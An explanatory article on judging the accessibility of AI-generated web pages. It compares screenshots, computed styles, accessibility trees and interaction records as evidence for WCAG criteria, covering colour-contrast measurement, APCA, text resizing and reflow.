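# Checking the accessibility of generated web interfaces: what a screenshot shows and what needs the page structure

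## Accessibility requirements and the evidence a judge can collect

Web accessibility means that people with disabilities can perceive, understand and operate a website. Developers have had shared standards for it since long before generative AI, but language models now routinely generate website code, as Aljedaani and Mollik (2026) note in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*. A generated page can look finished and still exclude people with disabilities. In one test, all 90 agent-built websites had accessibility violations.

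These pages therefore need a judge, which may be a human auditor, a rule-based checker (a program such as axe-core that runs fixed tests on a page loaded in a browser) or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and returns a verdict. A picture of the page, a list of its elements and a log of key presses support different kinds of conclusions, so a verdict is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the judge had.

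### People who depend on an accessible page

At least 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment, including refractive errors that glasses can correct, according to WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023). Most people with visual disabilities have some form of low vision rather than blindness. W3C's *Visual in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* describes low vision as including blurred sight, loss of part of the visual field, intolerance to light and difficulty telling bright areas from dim ones. Some people with low vision magnify the whole screen and see only a small part of it at a time. Others enlarge the text in the browser, and if the page layout is rigid, the enlarged lines overlap or run out of view.

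Blind users typically work with a screen reader, a program that speaks the content of the screen or sends it to a Braille display. A screen reader identifies headings, lists, links and buttons from the page's code, so a line of large bold text helps users navigate only if the code marks it as a heading. Blind users also need the keyboard because they cannot see a mouse pointer.

They share that need with many people who have physical disabilities. W3C's *Physical in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* lists mouth sticks, on-screen keyboards, and switches operated by foot or breath. Anyone who operates a page this way has to know which control has keyboard focus, meaning which one will receive the next key press. Speech input also uses the keyboard interface in the background. A user who says "click send email" gets the expected result when the button's name in the code matches its visible text.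 Other people use a mouse or a touch screen but have a tremor, pain or limited fine motor control. A checkbox that responds only to a click on its tiny square is a serious obstacle for them, but much less of one if it also responds to a click on its label. A control that the keyboard cannot reach may stop a blind user, a switch user and a speech user alike.

### How WCAG turns needs into requirements

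The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) turn such needs into testable requirements. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, maintains them. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robustness concerns compatibility with assistive technology such as screen readers. The principles are divided into thirteen guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria, the numbered requirements that determine whether a page conforms.

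Each number gives the principle, guideline and criterion in that order, so 2.5.8, Target Size (Minimum), is the eighth criterion of the fifth guideline under the second principle. It requires clickable areas of at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels, with exceptions, to help people with a tremor or poor dexterity. Criterion 1.4.3 sets a minimum contrast, chiefly for readers with low vision. Criterion 1.1.1 requires images to have text alternatives that a screen reader can speak, and 2.1.1 requires a page's functions to work from the keyboard.

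Each criterion also has a level, from A for the most basic requirements through AA to AAA. Level Access, an accessibility company, counts 86 criteria in WCAG 2.2, of which 31 are at A, 24 at AA and 31 at AAA. Conformance at AA requires meeting both the A and AA criteria, 55 in total, and is the usual target because most laws and policies that refer to WCAG name that level. Some criteria have a stricter version at a higher level. For example, 2.5.5, Target Size (Enhanced), is the AAA counterpart of 2.5.8. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, notes in its guidance that the W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites as a general policy, because some kinds of content cannot meet every AAA criterion.

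A site conforms only if it satisfies every criterion at its level. In W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report*, a criterion counts as satisfied if the site has nothing it applies to, so a page without video cannot fail the requirement for captions. Conformance also applies to full pages. The British Department for Education gives the example of a page that does not conform because it has an inaccessible data report embedded in it, even though the rest of the page meets the criteria. If several pages make up one process, conformance applies to the whole process. A judge who has seen only a screenshot of the top of one page can therefore find violations there, but cannot certify that the page or the site conforms.

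The requirements also depend on the WCAG version. WCAG 2.0 dates from 2008, 2.1 from 2018 and 2.2 from October 2023, with an update in December 2024. Version 2.2 added nine criteria, including Target Size (Minimum), removed one and left the rest unchanged. The website Sitebrunch reports that a new edition of the European standard EN 301 549, based on WCAG 2.2, came out in September 2026, but that the edition with legal force is still based on 2.1. A judge configured for 2.1 at level AA will not flag small buttons, which is correct under that version.

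W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a working draft of the standard, states that even content at level AAA, the highest conformance level, will not be accessible to everyone. WCAG was still the main frame of reference in the 33 studies of language models that Aljedaani and Mollik reviewed, and the evaluations often did not involve users with disabilities directly. Because the criteria are testable and shared, they are a reasonable basis for comparing judges, but a weaker one for claims about what a blind visitor will experience.

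### From source code to screen

A judge can use five kinds of evidence: the HTML source, the DOM with its computed styles, the accessibility tree, a screenshot, and a record of interaction. All but the HTML source require a browser. *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 2*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, describes how the browser parses the HTML, resolves the styles, runs the scripts and works out what to draw.

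The HTML source is the text that the language model wrote. A judge who sees only the source has to infer the finished page. Colours may be set in a separate style sheet, several style rules may compete for the same element, and a script may build much of the page after it loads. Correct markup also matters less in itself than it once did, because WCAG 2.2 dropped criterion 4.1.1 Parsing, which covered it. TetraLogical (2023), an accessibility consultancy, explains that markup errors that affect users still fall under other requirements, including 4.1.2 (Name, Role, Value) and 1.3.1 (Info and Relationships).

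The browser builds the Document Object Model (DOM) from the page's source. The DOM is a tree of the page's elements and their attributes, which scripts can then alter. The browser also resolves conflicts between style rules to get each element's computed style, which is its final colours, sizes and other style values. It then lays out the visible elements as boxes, each with a position and a size in CSS pixels. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* defines this unit as a visual angle of about 0.0213 degrees, independent of the physical pixels in a display. On a screen with twice the standard density, a button 20 CSS pixels wide is 40 pixels wide in a saved screenshot.

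Some information disappears at this stage. Browsers repair malformed markup as they parse it, so errors in the source can be missing from the DOM. The DOM also holds only one state at a time and does not include an error message that a script will insert after a failed submission. Computed styles describe single elements, so a caption's style gives the colour of its text but does not include the photograph behind it.

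The accessibility tree is the version of the page that the browser passes to assistive technology. Each node has a role, such as button or heading, and may have an accessible name, which is the text that identifies the element to assistive technology. It can also have states, such as checked or disabled. Developers can declare all three with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes. The browser derives the tree from the DOM and the layout. According to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, which documents the browser's rendering engine, assistive technology does not receive elements that a style rule hides, anything inside an element with the attribute aria-hidden="true", or plain span elements with no ARIA information. Text that exists only in a style sheet does enter the tree. An element with keyboard focus is always exposed, even if the page's code would otherwise hide it, so a key press can change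 the tree.

A screenshot and the accessibility tree both come from the page's layout. In Chromium, accessibility processing runs in parallel with drawing once layout is complete, so neither derives from the other. The screenshot shows things the tree lacks, such as overlapping elements, the background behind a line of text, and the subject of an illustration. But a judge cannot tell from pixels alone whether a blue rectangle with the word "Send" is a button in the code, what name a screen reader will speak for it, or how far its clickable area extends past its visible edge. A screenshot also captures only one window size and one moment.

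The last kind of evidence, the interaction record, is a log of what a person or program did to the page and what followed, including the keys pressed, the element that had focus after each one, and the changes on the page. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, gave model-driven agents browser tools that produce such logs. One tool activates tabs, radio buttons and dropdown controls and records the order in which they receive focus as it moves through them by keyboard. If focus keeps returning to the same control, the tool reports a possible keyboard trap, and the agent still has to check whether some reasonable key press moves focus away. An interaction record covers only the paths that somebody tried, and it depends on a working page. Mishra and colleagues tested saved copies, which open in a browser and respond to some input but may not reproduce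 the original site's log-ins, timers and server requests.

Rule-based checkers, often called "DOM-based", can use more than the HTML source. Suppose the HTML gives a paragraph the class "hint" and a separate style sheet turns that class grey. A program that reads only the HTML file finds no colour. A checker that runs inside the browser can read the colour and box dimensions the browser actually uses for the paragraph, so it can collect a lot of information about how a page looks without processing an image of it. Mishra and colleagues accordingly describe axe-core as working with rendered-document and browser information as well as HTML.

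### Which requirement needs which evidence

This table lists the evidence a judge needs to check each criterion in a typical case. The assignments are based on what each criterion requires, since the W3C does not tie its criteria to particular tools.

| Success criterion | Level | Evidence | What the judge has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | A | Accessibility tree and pixels | The image has a text alternative, and the text fits the picture |
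| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | A | Pixels and accessibility tree | What looks like a heading, list or group has that role in the code |
| 1.4.1 Use of Color | A | Pixels | Something besides colour conveys the information, such as an asterisk on a required field |
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | AA | Computed style; also pixels where text lies over an image | Text differs enough in luminance from its background |
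| 1.4.4 Resize Text | AA | Interaction and pixels | Text at 200 per cent loses no content or function |
| 1.4.10 Reflow | AA | Interaction, pixels and layout boxes | Ordinary text in a view 320 CSS pixels wide needs no sideways scrolling |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | A | Interaction | The page's functions work without a mouse |
| 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap | A | Interaction | Focus can leave every control it enters |
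| 2.4.3 Focus Order | A | Interaction and pixels | Focus moves in a sequence that suits the page's meaning and use |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | AA | Interaction and pixels | The user can see which control has focus |
| 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | AA | Computed style and layout boxes | Clickable areas are large enough or far enough apart |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | A | Accessibility tree and interaction | Controls have names and roles, and their states update in use |

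Half a dozen rows call for both a screenshot and another kind of evidence, and even the rows with one entry are simplifications. Mishra and colleagues point out that the evidence needed can differ between checks within a single criterion, so the criteria themselves do not fall into separate classes. For example, inspecting the DOM may reveal a suspicious focus attribute, but only pressing the Tab key shows where focus goes.

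Their agent used several kinds of evidence to assess 1.1.1 on the landing page of OpenStax, a textbook publisher. It first ran a selection of axe-core's rules, which found no violations. It then queried the images and the surrounding DOM and took a screenshot. Several images had empty text alternatives, which is correct only for decorative images. The agent judged some of these images decorative and others informative, and reported the informative ones. Human auditors had also recorded a failure of 1.1.1 for OpenStax, though they may not have had the same images in mind. The axe-core result was still accurate, because the rules tested for something narrower than the criterion.

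### A sign-up page with five defects

One invented page will serve as the example from here on. A developer asks a language model for a sign-up page and receives a tidy form. It has an illustration at the top, an email field with a line of small helper text, a password field, two icon buttons, a control with the words "Create account" and a footer with links. The page has these defects:

- The helper text is grey, #999999 in the notation of style sheets, on a white background.
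- The two icon buttons measure 20 by 20 CSS pixels each, with a gap of 2 CSS pixels between them.
- The "Create account" control is a div, HTML's generic container. A style sheet makes it look like a button, and a script makes it respond to a click.
- The illustration has the attribute alt="image", so its alt text, the text alternative in the code, is the single word "image".
- The page's tabindex attributes, which influence the order in which the Tab key visits elements, send focus from the email field straight to the footer.

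## Colour contrast: measuring it from pixels and from computed styles

The grey helper text on the sign-up page looks faint, but a judge has to measure its contrast because criterion 1.4.3 sets a numerical minimum. A program can sample the colours in a screenshot, or it can read the colours the browser assigned to the text and whatever is behind it. The two methods often give different answers even for plain text on a plain background, mainly because the letters on a screen contain many colours that aren't in any style sheet.

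### The formula and its thresholds

A colour such as #999999 consists of three hexadecimal numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The numbers do not rise in proportion to light. Hexadecimal 99 is 153, or 60 per cent of the maximum, yet a grey with that value has only about 32 per cent of the luminance of white. The calculation in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast (Level AA)* therefore starts by linearising each channel, which means converting it back to an amount of light. Divide the channel by 255 and call the result c. Then:

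- if c is at most 0.04045, the linear value is c / 12.92;
- otherwise it is ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

The relative luminance of the colour is a weighted sum of the three linear values:

L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Green counts most because it contributes most to perceived brightness. Black has a luminance of 0 and white of 1. With L1 as the lighter colour and L2 as the darker, the contrast ratio is:

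(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The added 0.05 stands for flare, the ambient light a screen reflects. Black on white comes to 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1. Some older code uses 0.03928 instead of 0.04045, but the results are identical because no colour value from 0 to 255 falls between the two cut-offs.

For the helper text, c is 0.6 in all three channels, and ((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 is about 0.3185. The weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.3185. Against white the ratio is 1.05 / 0.3685, or about 2.85:1.

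Normal text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 and large text 3:1. Large means at least 18 points (24 CSS pixels), or 14 points (about 18.5 CSS pixels) if bold. The helper text fails at any size. Interface components and meaningful graphics need 3:1 under a separate criterion, 1.4.11. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* also rules out rounding, so 4.499:1 fails. On white, the common grey #777777 fails at 4.48:1, while #767676, one step darker, passes at 4.54:1. No one can see that difference, but a method that misreads a colour by a single step can get the result wrong.

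### Measuring a screenshot

A judge with only a screenshot must first find the text, usually with optical character recognition (OCR), which returns a box around each word or line. It then sorts the pixels in each box into text and background, typically by brightness, chooses one colour to represent each group, and puts the two colours into the contrast formula.

*Widget2Code* (2025), a study of models that turn pictures of small app widgets into code, measures contrast from pixels to compare a generated widget with the original. One measure converts the whole image to greyscale, finds the 95th and 5th percentiles of luminance, adds 0.05 to each and divides the first by the second. Another averages the contrast ratios inside the OCR boxes. These measures are sensible for judging resemblance but would make a poor accessibility check. If dark text covers less than 5 per cent of a light picture,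 the 5th percentile misses the text. An average can hide a line with poor contrast, since three lines at 12:1 and a caption at 2:1 have a mean of 9.5:1. OCR may well also miss text that is too faint to read.

Anti-aliasing makes the text colour hard to choose from pixels. Where a letter covers only part of a pixel, the browser blends the text colour with the background so that the edge looks smooth. A pixel half covered by #999999 text on white gets a value of 204 in each channel, midway between 153 and 255. The result is #CCCCCC, which has a contrast ratio of about 1.6:1 against white. The table gives approximate values for the helper text and for the slightly darker grey that passes, assuming that the browser blends the channel values directly.

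| Share of the pixel covered | #999999 text appears as | Ratio to white | #767676 text appears as | Ratio to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | #999999 | 2.85:1 | #767676 | 4.54:1 |
| Three quarters | #B3B3B3 | 2.1:1 | #989898 | 2.9:1 |
| Half | #CCCCCC | 1.6:1 | #BBBBBB | 1.9:1 |
| A quarter | #E6E6E6 | 1.2:1 | #DDDDDD | 1.4:1 |

The helper text fails with or without the error, which changes only the size of the failure. But the error turns a pass into a fail for #767676, because any average that includes edge pixels drops below 4.5:1. The error is largest for small text, whose strokes may be only about a pixel wide. A program can reduce it by taking the darkest colour in the box, or by capturing the page at a higher pixel density so that more pixels lie fully inside the strokes. Shrinking the screenshot blends neighbouring pixels again and increases the error.

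### Which colours count

For 1.4.3, W3C advises evaluators to take colours from the browser, or from the markup and style sheets, and not from the text as it appears on screen, because authors cannot control how a visitor's device smooths fonts. The U.S. Access Board's test steps, *8. Contrast*, include the same advice. WCAG's definition of contrast ratio is more permissive, with a note that evaluators can measure text with anti-aliasing turned off. Lauke's *Colour contrast measurement techniques* (2023) is a reply to Steve Green, who had noticed that the note uses "can" rather than "must" and concluded that no single method is right.

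W3C also publishes a rule for automated testing, *Text has minimum contrast*, which does use pixels. It counts a pixel in a character as foreground if changing the CSS text colour changes that pixel, even if the character only partly covers it. All other pixels in a box around the character, with a one-pixel margin, are background. The rule then takes the highest contrast ratio between any foreground pixel and any background pixel. On the sign-up page, the fully covered pixels give the highest ratio, 2.85:1, so the pale edges don't affect the result. But to apply the definition exactly, a program has to change the text colour and redraw the page, which is impossible with a saved screenshot.

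Very thin type causes problems for both approaches. If a stroke never fills a whole pixel, the declared colour may not appear anywhere on screen. The text could then fail the pixel-based rule even though its declared colours meet the minimum. W3C acknowledges that thin text can nominally pass but look much fainter than its declared colour, and it encourages authors to use thicker strokes or stronger colours without requiring either. A screenshot of thin type is therefore weak evidence about conformance, though it is fairly good evidence of what a person with low vision has to read.

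### How axe-core computes a ratio

The color-contrast rule in Deque's axe-core starts from computed styles. According to Rocket Validator, which runs axe-core across whole websites, the rule compares each text element's computed text colour with its computed background colour. The font size and weight determine which threshold applies.

Finding the background colour is harder than finding the text colour, because a paragraph often has no background of its own. The colour behind it may come from a card, a page section or the page itself. The program therefore collects the elements behind the text and calculates a single colour from them. If a layer is partly transparent, the program mixes its colour with the one underneath, so at opacity a, the result is a times the layer's colour plus (1 − a) times the colour below. One of Rocket Validator's examples has #777777 text in a box that is white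 at 30 per cent opacity, on top of #CCCCCC. The mixed background is about #DBDBDB and the contrast ratio is about 3.2:1, whereas a program that ignored the opacity would report 4.48:1.

Text can be transparent too. W3C's test rule includes an example of black text at 30 per cent opacity on white, which has a contrast ratio of 2.1:1. A program that read only the word "black" would calculate 21:1. According to Deque University's *Elements must meet minimum color contrast ratio thresholds*, axe-core accounts for transparency in the background but has more difficulty with transparency in the foreground.

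According to the *axe-core* documentation, the colour contrast rule does not work in JSDOM, which imitates a browser's DOM without drawing the page. Even in a real browser, axe-core can pick the wrong background. *Color contrast miscalculated due to dark color-scheme background misinterpreted as #ffffff*, a report by the user fdelapena on version 4.10.0, describes a dark-mode page whose background came from the browser's defaults. Axe-core treated the background as white when it was probably black. The text colour, #9E9EFF, has a contrast ratio of about 2.4:1 on white and 8.8:1 on black, so axe-core flagged a link that a screenshot would have shown was easy to read. This looks like a counterexample to Deque University's description of axe-core as returning no false positives.

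### Photographs, gradients and overlapping elements

Axe-core marks some contrast results "incomplete" instead of pass or fail, which means that a person should review them. The *color-contrast* page in the documentation for Accessibility Insights, a testing tool that uses axe-core's contrast rule, lists the conditions. They include a background colour the program can't determine because of an image or gradient, a text colour it can't determine because of transparency, an overlapping element, and text that is very short or contains non-text characters. A ratio of exactly 1:1 also needs review, since the author may have hidden the text on purpose or the program may have misread a colour.

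When the background is a photograph, the computed style contains only the image file's address, not the luminance values needed to calculate contrast. A gradient's style defines many colours, and the layout determines which of them lie behind a given letter.

Overlapping elements cause a different problem, because the one on top may be opaque, see-through or empty. A proposed change to the checker's code, *fix(color-contrast): ignore overlapping elements that do not interfere with the background color*, would make it skip empty elements, which some popular button designs place over their text. A reviewer objected that an element that looks empty in the code may still paint something, for instance through a shadow, a filter or a scrollbar. The checker needs a separate test for each such exception, whereas a screenshot shows the finished result regardless of what produced it.

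Pixels are therefore most useful where computed styles are not enough, and a program can take the text colour from the code and the background from the picture. *ColorA11Y* (Siu, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026) presents a design editor that takes a similar approach. The text is still an editable object, so the editor has its exact colour. It samples every background colour within one pixel of the letters, computes a contrast ratio for each and keeps the lowest. The paper also cites earlier work by Almeida and Duarte, who found that many popular contrast checkers misrepresent backgrounds that are not solid and return wrong verdicts. For those backgrounds, reporting "incomplete" is more accurate than reporting a definite ratio.

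Using the lowest ratio can change the result, however. A white caption might run across a photograph, partly over dark trees and partly over pale sky. A letter that straddles the edge of the trees would fail in ColorA11Y but pass W3C's test rule, which uses the highest contrast around each character. W3C treats only a failure as conclusive. If no pair of pixels has enough contrast, the text fails, but text that passes still needs further checking. W3C adds that there is no clear method for judging legibility when only some pixels have enough contrast. Accessibility Insights takes a more cautious approach, in which testers measure where contrast appears lowest. Two judges can therefore measure the same screenshot correctly and still disagree about the caption.

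### Exemptions and hidden states

A ratio below the threshold is a violation only if the criterion applies to the text. The criterion does not apply to inactive controls, logos, pure decoration, or text in a picture with other significant content, such as a street sign in a photograph.

A pale grey "Create account" button is exempt from the contrast requirement if the form keeps it disabled until the visitor has filled in every field, but it fails if it is active. The two buttons can look identical in a screenshot, and the difference is an attribute in the DOM. The exemption can also cover text outside the control. One example in W3C's test rule is a grey label, "My name", which is exempt because the field it belongs to is disabled, although the label's own style doesn't show this.

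Every kind of program has trouble with logos and decorative text. W3C's test rule makes no exception for logos because they are usually images, so a brand name set as ordinary text can fail the rule but still meet the criterion. Text is decorative if someone could rearrange or replace the words without changing the meaning. Applying that test requires understanding the page, which gives a person or a vision-language model an advantage over a fixed rule.

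A screenshot also shows text size only roughly, because the contrast threshold depends on the size in CSS pixels, not in the saved image's pixels. W3C warns that image editors assume different pixel densities and advises evaluators to get the size from the browser.

Criterion 1.4.3 also covers text that is visible only in some states of the page. This includes error messages, text that appears when a control has focus or the pointer rests on it, and placeholder text, which disappears once the visitor types. A judge has to put the page into each state before measuring these colours, whether from pixels or from computed styles.

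### Borders, icons and colour as the only signal

Criterion 1.4.11, Non-text Contrast, requires a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 against adjacent colours for the visual information that identifies a control or its state, and for the parts of a graphic needed to understand it. In one of W3C's examples, a checkbox with a #9D9D9D border on white fails because its contrast ratio is 2.7:1.

Contrast for controls and graphics is calculated the same way as for text, but the judge must first decide what to measure. A button with a readable label does not need a visible border, so a pale border is not a violation. A text field with no label and only a pale outline fails, because nothing else shows that the field is there. For a graphic with several colours or a gradient, W3C's procedure is to find the area with the least contrast and, if it is below 3:1, ask whether the graphic would still make sense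 if that area were invisible. This check requires looking at the picture, and a later section gives one trained model's scores on it.

Even so, a screenshot is not always enough. The browser's standard focus outline is exempt from the 3:1 requirement if the author leaves it unchanged, but an identical outline set by the author is not. Only the style sheet shows which it is. The requirement also depends on the state being shown. The tick in a checkbox must contrast with the box around it, but a grey glow that appears under the pointer need not, since the pointer itself shows where it is.

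Criterion 1.4.1, Use of Color, prohibits using colour as the only means of conveying information, and W3C uses a star rating to show how it differs from 1.4.11. If the stars have black outlines and the filled ones differ only in being yellow instead of white, the rating probably fails 1.4.1. If the stars are pale yellow on white with no outline, the contrast is 1.2:1 and they fail 1.4.11. A button whose only change on focus is to a darker blue fails 1.4.1 but is outside the scope of 1.4.11.

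Links within a paragraph are the part of 1.4.1 that a program can most easily measure. W3C accepts a link without an underline if its colour has a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 with the surrounding text, because the reader can then rely on brightness as well as hue. The usual browser blue, #0000EE, has a ratio of 9.4:1 on white but only about 2.2:1 against black text. A developer who removes the underline and keeps the default colours therefore breaks 1.4.1 while passing 1.4.3. Axe-core has a rule for links in blocks of text, which uses the same background calculation as its color-contrast rule. Measuring a ratio is not enough to check a chart legend or a required field shown in red, because the judge has to work out what the colour means and whether anything else on the page conveys it.

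### An audit of declared colours

Some programs read colours straight from the source, without a browser. Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez (2026), in *Colour Contrast on the Web*, tried this on archived pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of much of the web each month. They selected the 500 domains with the most captures in the February 2026 crawl and obtained 428 usable homepages. Of these, 240 had at least one colour declaration in the HTML file itself, and the other 188 had none.

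They extracted 4,327 distinct pairs of text and background colour from the 240 pages. Of these, 1,771 (40.9 per cent) fell below 4.5:1. The median site passed on 62.7 per cent of its pairs, and 49 sites passed on all of them. Anyone can rerun the analysis on the same archive and get the same numbers, which is rarely true of studies of live websites.

It is less clear what the numbers measure, because Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez did not fetch external style sheets, run scripts or resolve CSS variables, and they could not tell which rules applied to visible text or how large that text was. They counted each pair of text and background colours once, whether it applied to an entire article or to no text. When a rule set only one of the two colours, they assumed black for a missing text colour and white for a missing background.

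These assumptions can produce failures on their own. A site might declare white text in one rule and the dark banner behind it in another. The audit would record white on white, at 1:1, and black text on the dark banner, and both pairs would fail although every visitor sees white on dark. Several of the worst performers, including the homepages of the US Air Force and the University of Adelaide, had just one failing pair, with a ratio of 1.0:1, which is more likely to come from a missing background than from invisible text. The comparison between sectors is also weak. The 14 government sites had an average pass rate of 49.7 per cent, below the overall mean of 59.8, which does not fit Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez's suggestion that regulation may lead government and education sites to invest more in compliance.

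They also cite WebAIM, which tests a million homepages each year in a real browser and has recently found contrast errors on over 75 per cent of them. In the Common Crawl audit, 79.6 per cent of sites had a failing pair. The figures are close, but WebAIM tests rendered pages and the audit read declarations, so neither figure confirms the other. Reading declarations would miss fewer colours on a generated page that keeps all its styles in one HTML file, but the program would still have to guess which background goes with which text.

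### APCA and the criticism of the formula

Critics argue that the contrast ratio, the standard used so far to judge the measuring methods, predicts legibility poorly. A University of Kent blog post quotes the developer of a rival formula, who objects that the ratio is nearly linear in the amount of light, whereas human perception is not. Two pairs of colours with the same ratio can therefore look unequal in contrast, and the developer considers this mismatch worst between dark colours.

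The Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA) is a rival to the WCAG contrast ratio. The University of Bath's *The times they are a-changin' (for how we measure colour contrast)* (2024) explains that APCA produces a lightness contrast value, Lc, designed for screens that emit their own light and meant to work equally well for dark and light colours. Swapping the text and background colours leaves a WCAG ratio unchanged but alters the APCA value, which is negative for light text on dark. The contrast needed also depends on the size and weight of the font.

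*Is light text on dark harder to read*, a comment by APCA's developer in an online discussion, gives two examples of brown text on black. The colour #765313 has a WCAG ratio of 3:1, which is enough for large text, but its APCA value is only 19, and APCA recommends at least 40 for large text. The lighter #996C15 reaches 4.5:1, which would pass for normal text, and has an APCA value of 32. The developer reports being unable to read either. These cases are striking, but they come from the person who designed the alternative to WCAG's measure. Calling a WCAG pass false also requires some other measure of legibility, and the only ones used here are APCA and one person's eyesight.

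On mid-grey backgrounds, the formulas lead to opposite choices of text colour. Under WCAG, black text on a background of luminance L has a contrast ratio of (L + 0.05) / 0.05, and white text has 1.05 / (L + 0.05). The product of these ratios is always 21, so on any solid background the better of the two is at least √21, or about 4.58, which meets the 4.5:1 minimum. The ratios are equal at a grey value of about 117 out of 255, and black has the higher contrast on anything lighter. *Contrast-Aware Annotation for Statistical Graphics* (2026), which presents a package for labelling charts, reports that black text reached 4.5:1 on 64.6 per cent of 5,256 simulated backgrounds and white text on 37.0 per cent.

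Waller (2022), of the University of Cambridge's Engineering Design Centre, points out that APCA still favours white text on greys from 118 up to somewhere in the 160s. On #919191, in the middle of that range, black text has a WCAG ratio of about 6.7:1 and white text about 3.2:1, yet APCA rates the white text as more legible. Waller invites readers to judge for themselves by moving back from the screen until the numbers on the sample become slightly hard to read, though the answer may differ between readers.

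W3C bases its present thresholds on 3:1, the ratio that older ISO and ANSI display standards recommend for people with standard vision. Research associates visual acuity of 20/40, typical at about age 80, with a loss of contrast sensitivity of roughly 1.5 times, so W3C multiplies 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5:1. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the 7:1 of the stricter AAA criterion. Because the formula uses luminance and ignores hue, it also works for most forms of colour vision deficiency without a separate calculation for each. The reasoning from visual acuity is a good argument for a margin above 3:1, but a weaker answer to the complaint about dark colours, because it assumes that a given ratio means the same thing for dark colours as for light ones.

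In the September 2026 working draft of WCAG 3, the successor to WCAG 2, W3C (2026) lists the contrast algorithm as yet to be determined, though it assumes that the algorithm will take text size and weight into account. The accompanying test procedure, W3C's *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)*, has a placeholder where the formula should be. Many people believe that W3C has already chosen APCA, and *DesignChecker* (2024), a research tool for blind and low-vision web developers, uses APCA as the WCAG 3 contrast measure. But in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026*, Roselli (2026) reports that the working group removed APCA from the draft in July 2023, after it failed to win enough support to advance beyond the exploratory stage. APCA's creator has described the versions that appeared in the draft as obsolete.

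Roselli does not expect WCAG 3 before 2030 and warns that replacing the WCAG 2 formula with APCA carries legal risk. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* recommends meeting the WCAG 2.2 criteria as the best way to prepare for WCAG 3. A judge that reports conformance therefore has to use the WCAG 2 ratio, and can add an APCA value as extra information on legibility. By that ratio, white text on #919191 fails at normal size, even if most readers would prefer it to black text, and the brown text on black passes.

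## Text size, target size and layout under zoom

A screenshot shows that the helper text on the sign-up page is small and pale. WCAG sets no minimum font size, so even text of 9 CSS pixels does not violate a criterion by its size alone. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Tips for Meeting WCAG Requirements for “Text Spacing”* (2024) corrects the common belief that there is a minimum. Font size does, however, affect which contrast threshold applies.

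Three WCAG criteria at level AA cover how a page behaves when readers adjust it: text has to remain usable when enlarged to 200 per cent (1.4.4), content has to fit a view 320 CSS pixels wide (1.4.10), and the page has to work with wider text spacing (1.4.12). A single screenshot shows the page before any of these changes, so a judge has to render it several times. WCAG also sets a minimum size for buttons and links. One rendering is usually enough to measure them, but measurements taken from a saved screenshot are unreliable.

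### Enlargement to 200 per cent

Criterion 1.4.4 mainly helps people with milder visual impairments who do not use a screen magnifier. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.4 Resize Text (Level AA)* specifies that resizing text to 200 per cent means doubling its width and height, and that captions and images of text are exempt.

The page has to work with at least one method of enlargement, either browser zoom, which scales everything, or text-only enlargement, which some browsers also offer. If text-only enlargement cuts off the helper text but zoom leaves it readable, the page meets the criterion, and a judge who tried only text-only enlargement would wrongly report a violation. The page also has to work at every step the browser offers between 100 and 200 per cent. A layout can break at 150 per cent and recover at 200, once it has switched to its narrow version, so screenshots at 100 and 200 per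 cent may not be enough.

Zooming in makes each CSS pixel larger, so fewer of them fit in the window. A window 1280 CSS pixels wide at normal size is 640 wide at 200 per cent. Text sized in viewport units, which are percentages of the window's dimensions, therefore stays the same size on the screen however far the reader zooms. For example, text set at 2 per cent of the window's width is 25.6 CSS pixels high at normal size and 12.8 at 200 per cent, where each CSS pixel is twice as large. A screenshot at normal size does not reveal the problem, but comparing it with one at 200 per cent does, as does reading the style sheet.

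Screenshots can also suggest a violation where there is none. W3C accepts shortened text in a control, such as a subject line in a webmail list, if users can reveal the full text by activating the control or moving focus to it, and if something besides the cut-off text indicates that they can. The test procedure in the U.S. Access Board's *22. Resize Text* therefore covers the page's functions after enlargement as well as its appearance.

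### Reflow at 320 CSS pixels

If lines do not wrap when a reader zooms in, the reader has to scroll sideways and back for every line. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)* explains that ordinary content must not need scrolling in two directions at a width of 320 CSS pixels. That is the width of a 1280-pixel window at 400 per cent zoom, so a program can test this by setting the viewport, the area in which the browser shows the page, to 320 CSS pixels wide. The viewport size cannot be reliably inferred from the screen resolution, because the scrollbar and the browser's own controls take up space. In one of W3C's examples, a browser at 400 per cent zoom on a 1280 by 1024 display had a viewport of only 318 by 236.

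An easy automated test checks whether the page is wider than the viewport. It catches many failures but also flags some pages that conform, because the criterion exempts content that needs a two-dimensional layout, such as maps, video, data tables and toolbars that must stay in view during editing. In another W3C example, an oversized video gives the whole page a horizontal scrollbar, but the page passes because everything else fits. A page with a wide table fails if the paragraphs below the table also run off the screen. The text inside each table cell has to fit too. Layout boxes show which elements cross the edge, but a person or program still has to decide whether those elements need the extra width.

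The opposite error can occur when a style rule hides whatever extends beyond the edge, because the page then has no scrollbar even though the reader has lost part of the content. Narrow layouts tend to move the navigation links behind a menu button. W3C does not count that as a loss if readers can still open the menu, but a screenshot doesn't show whether the button works.

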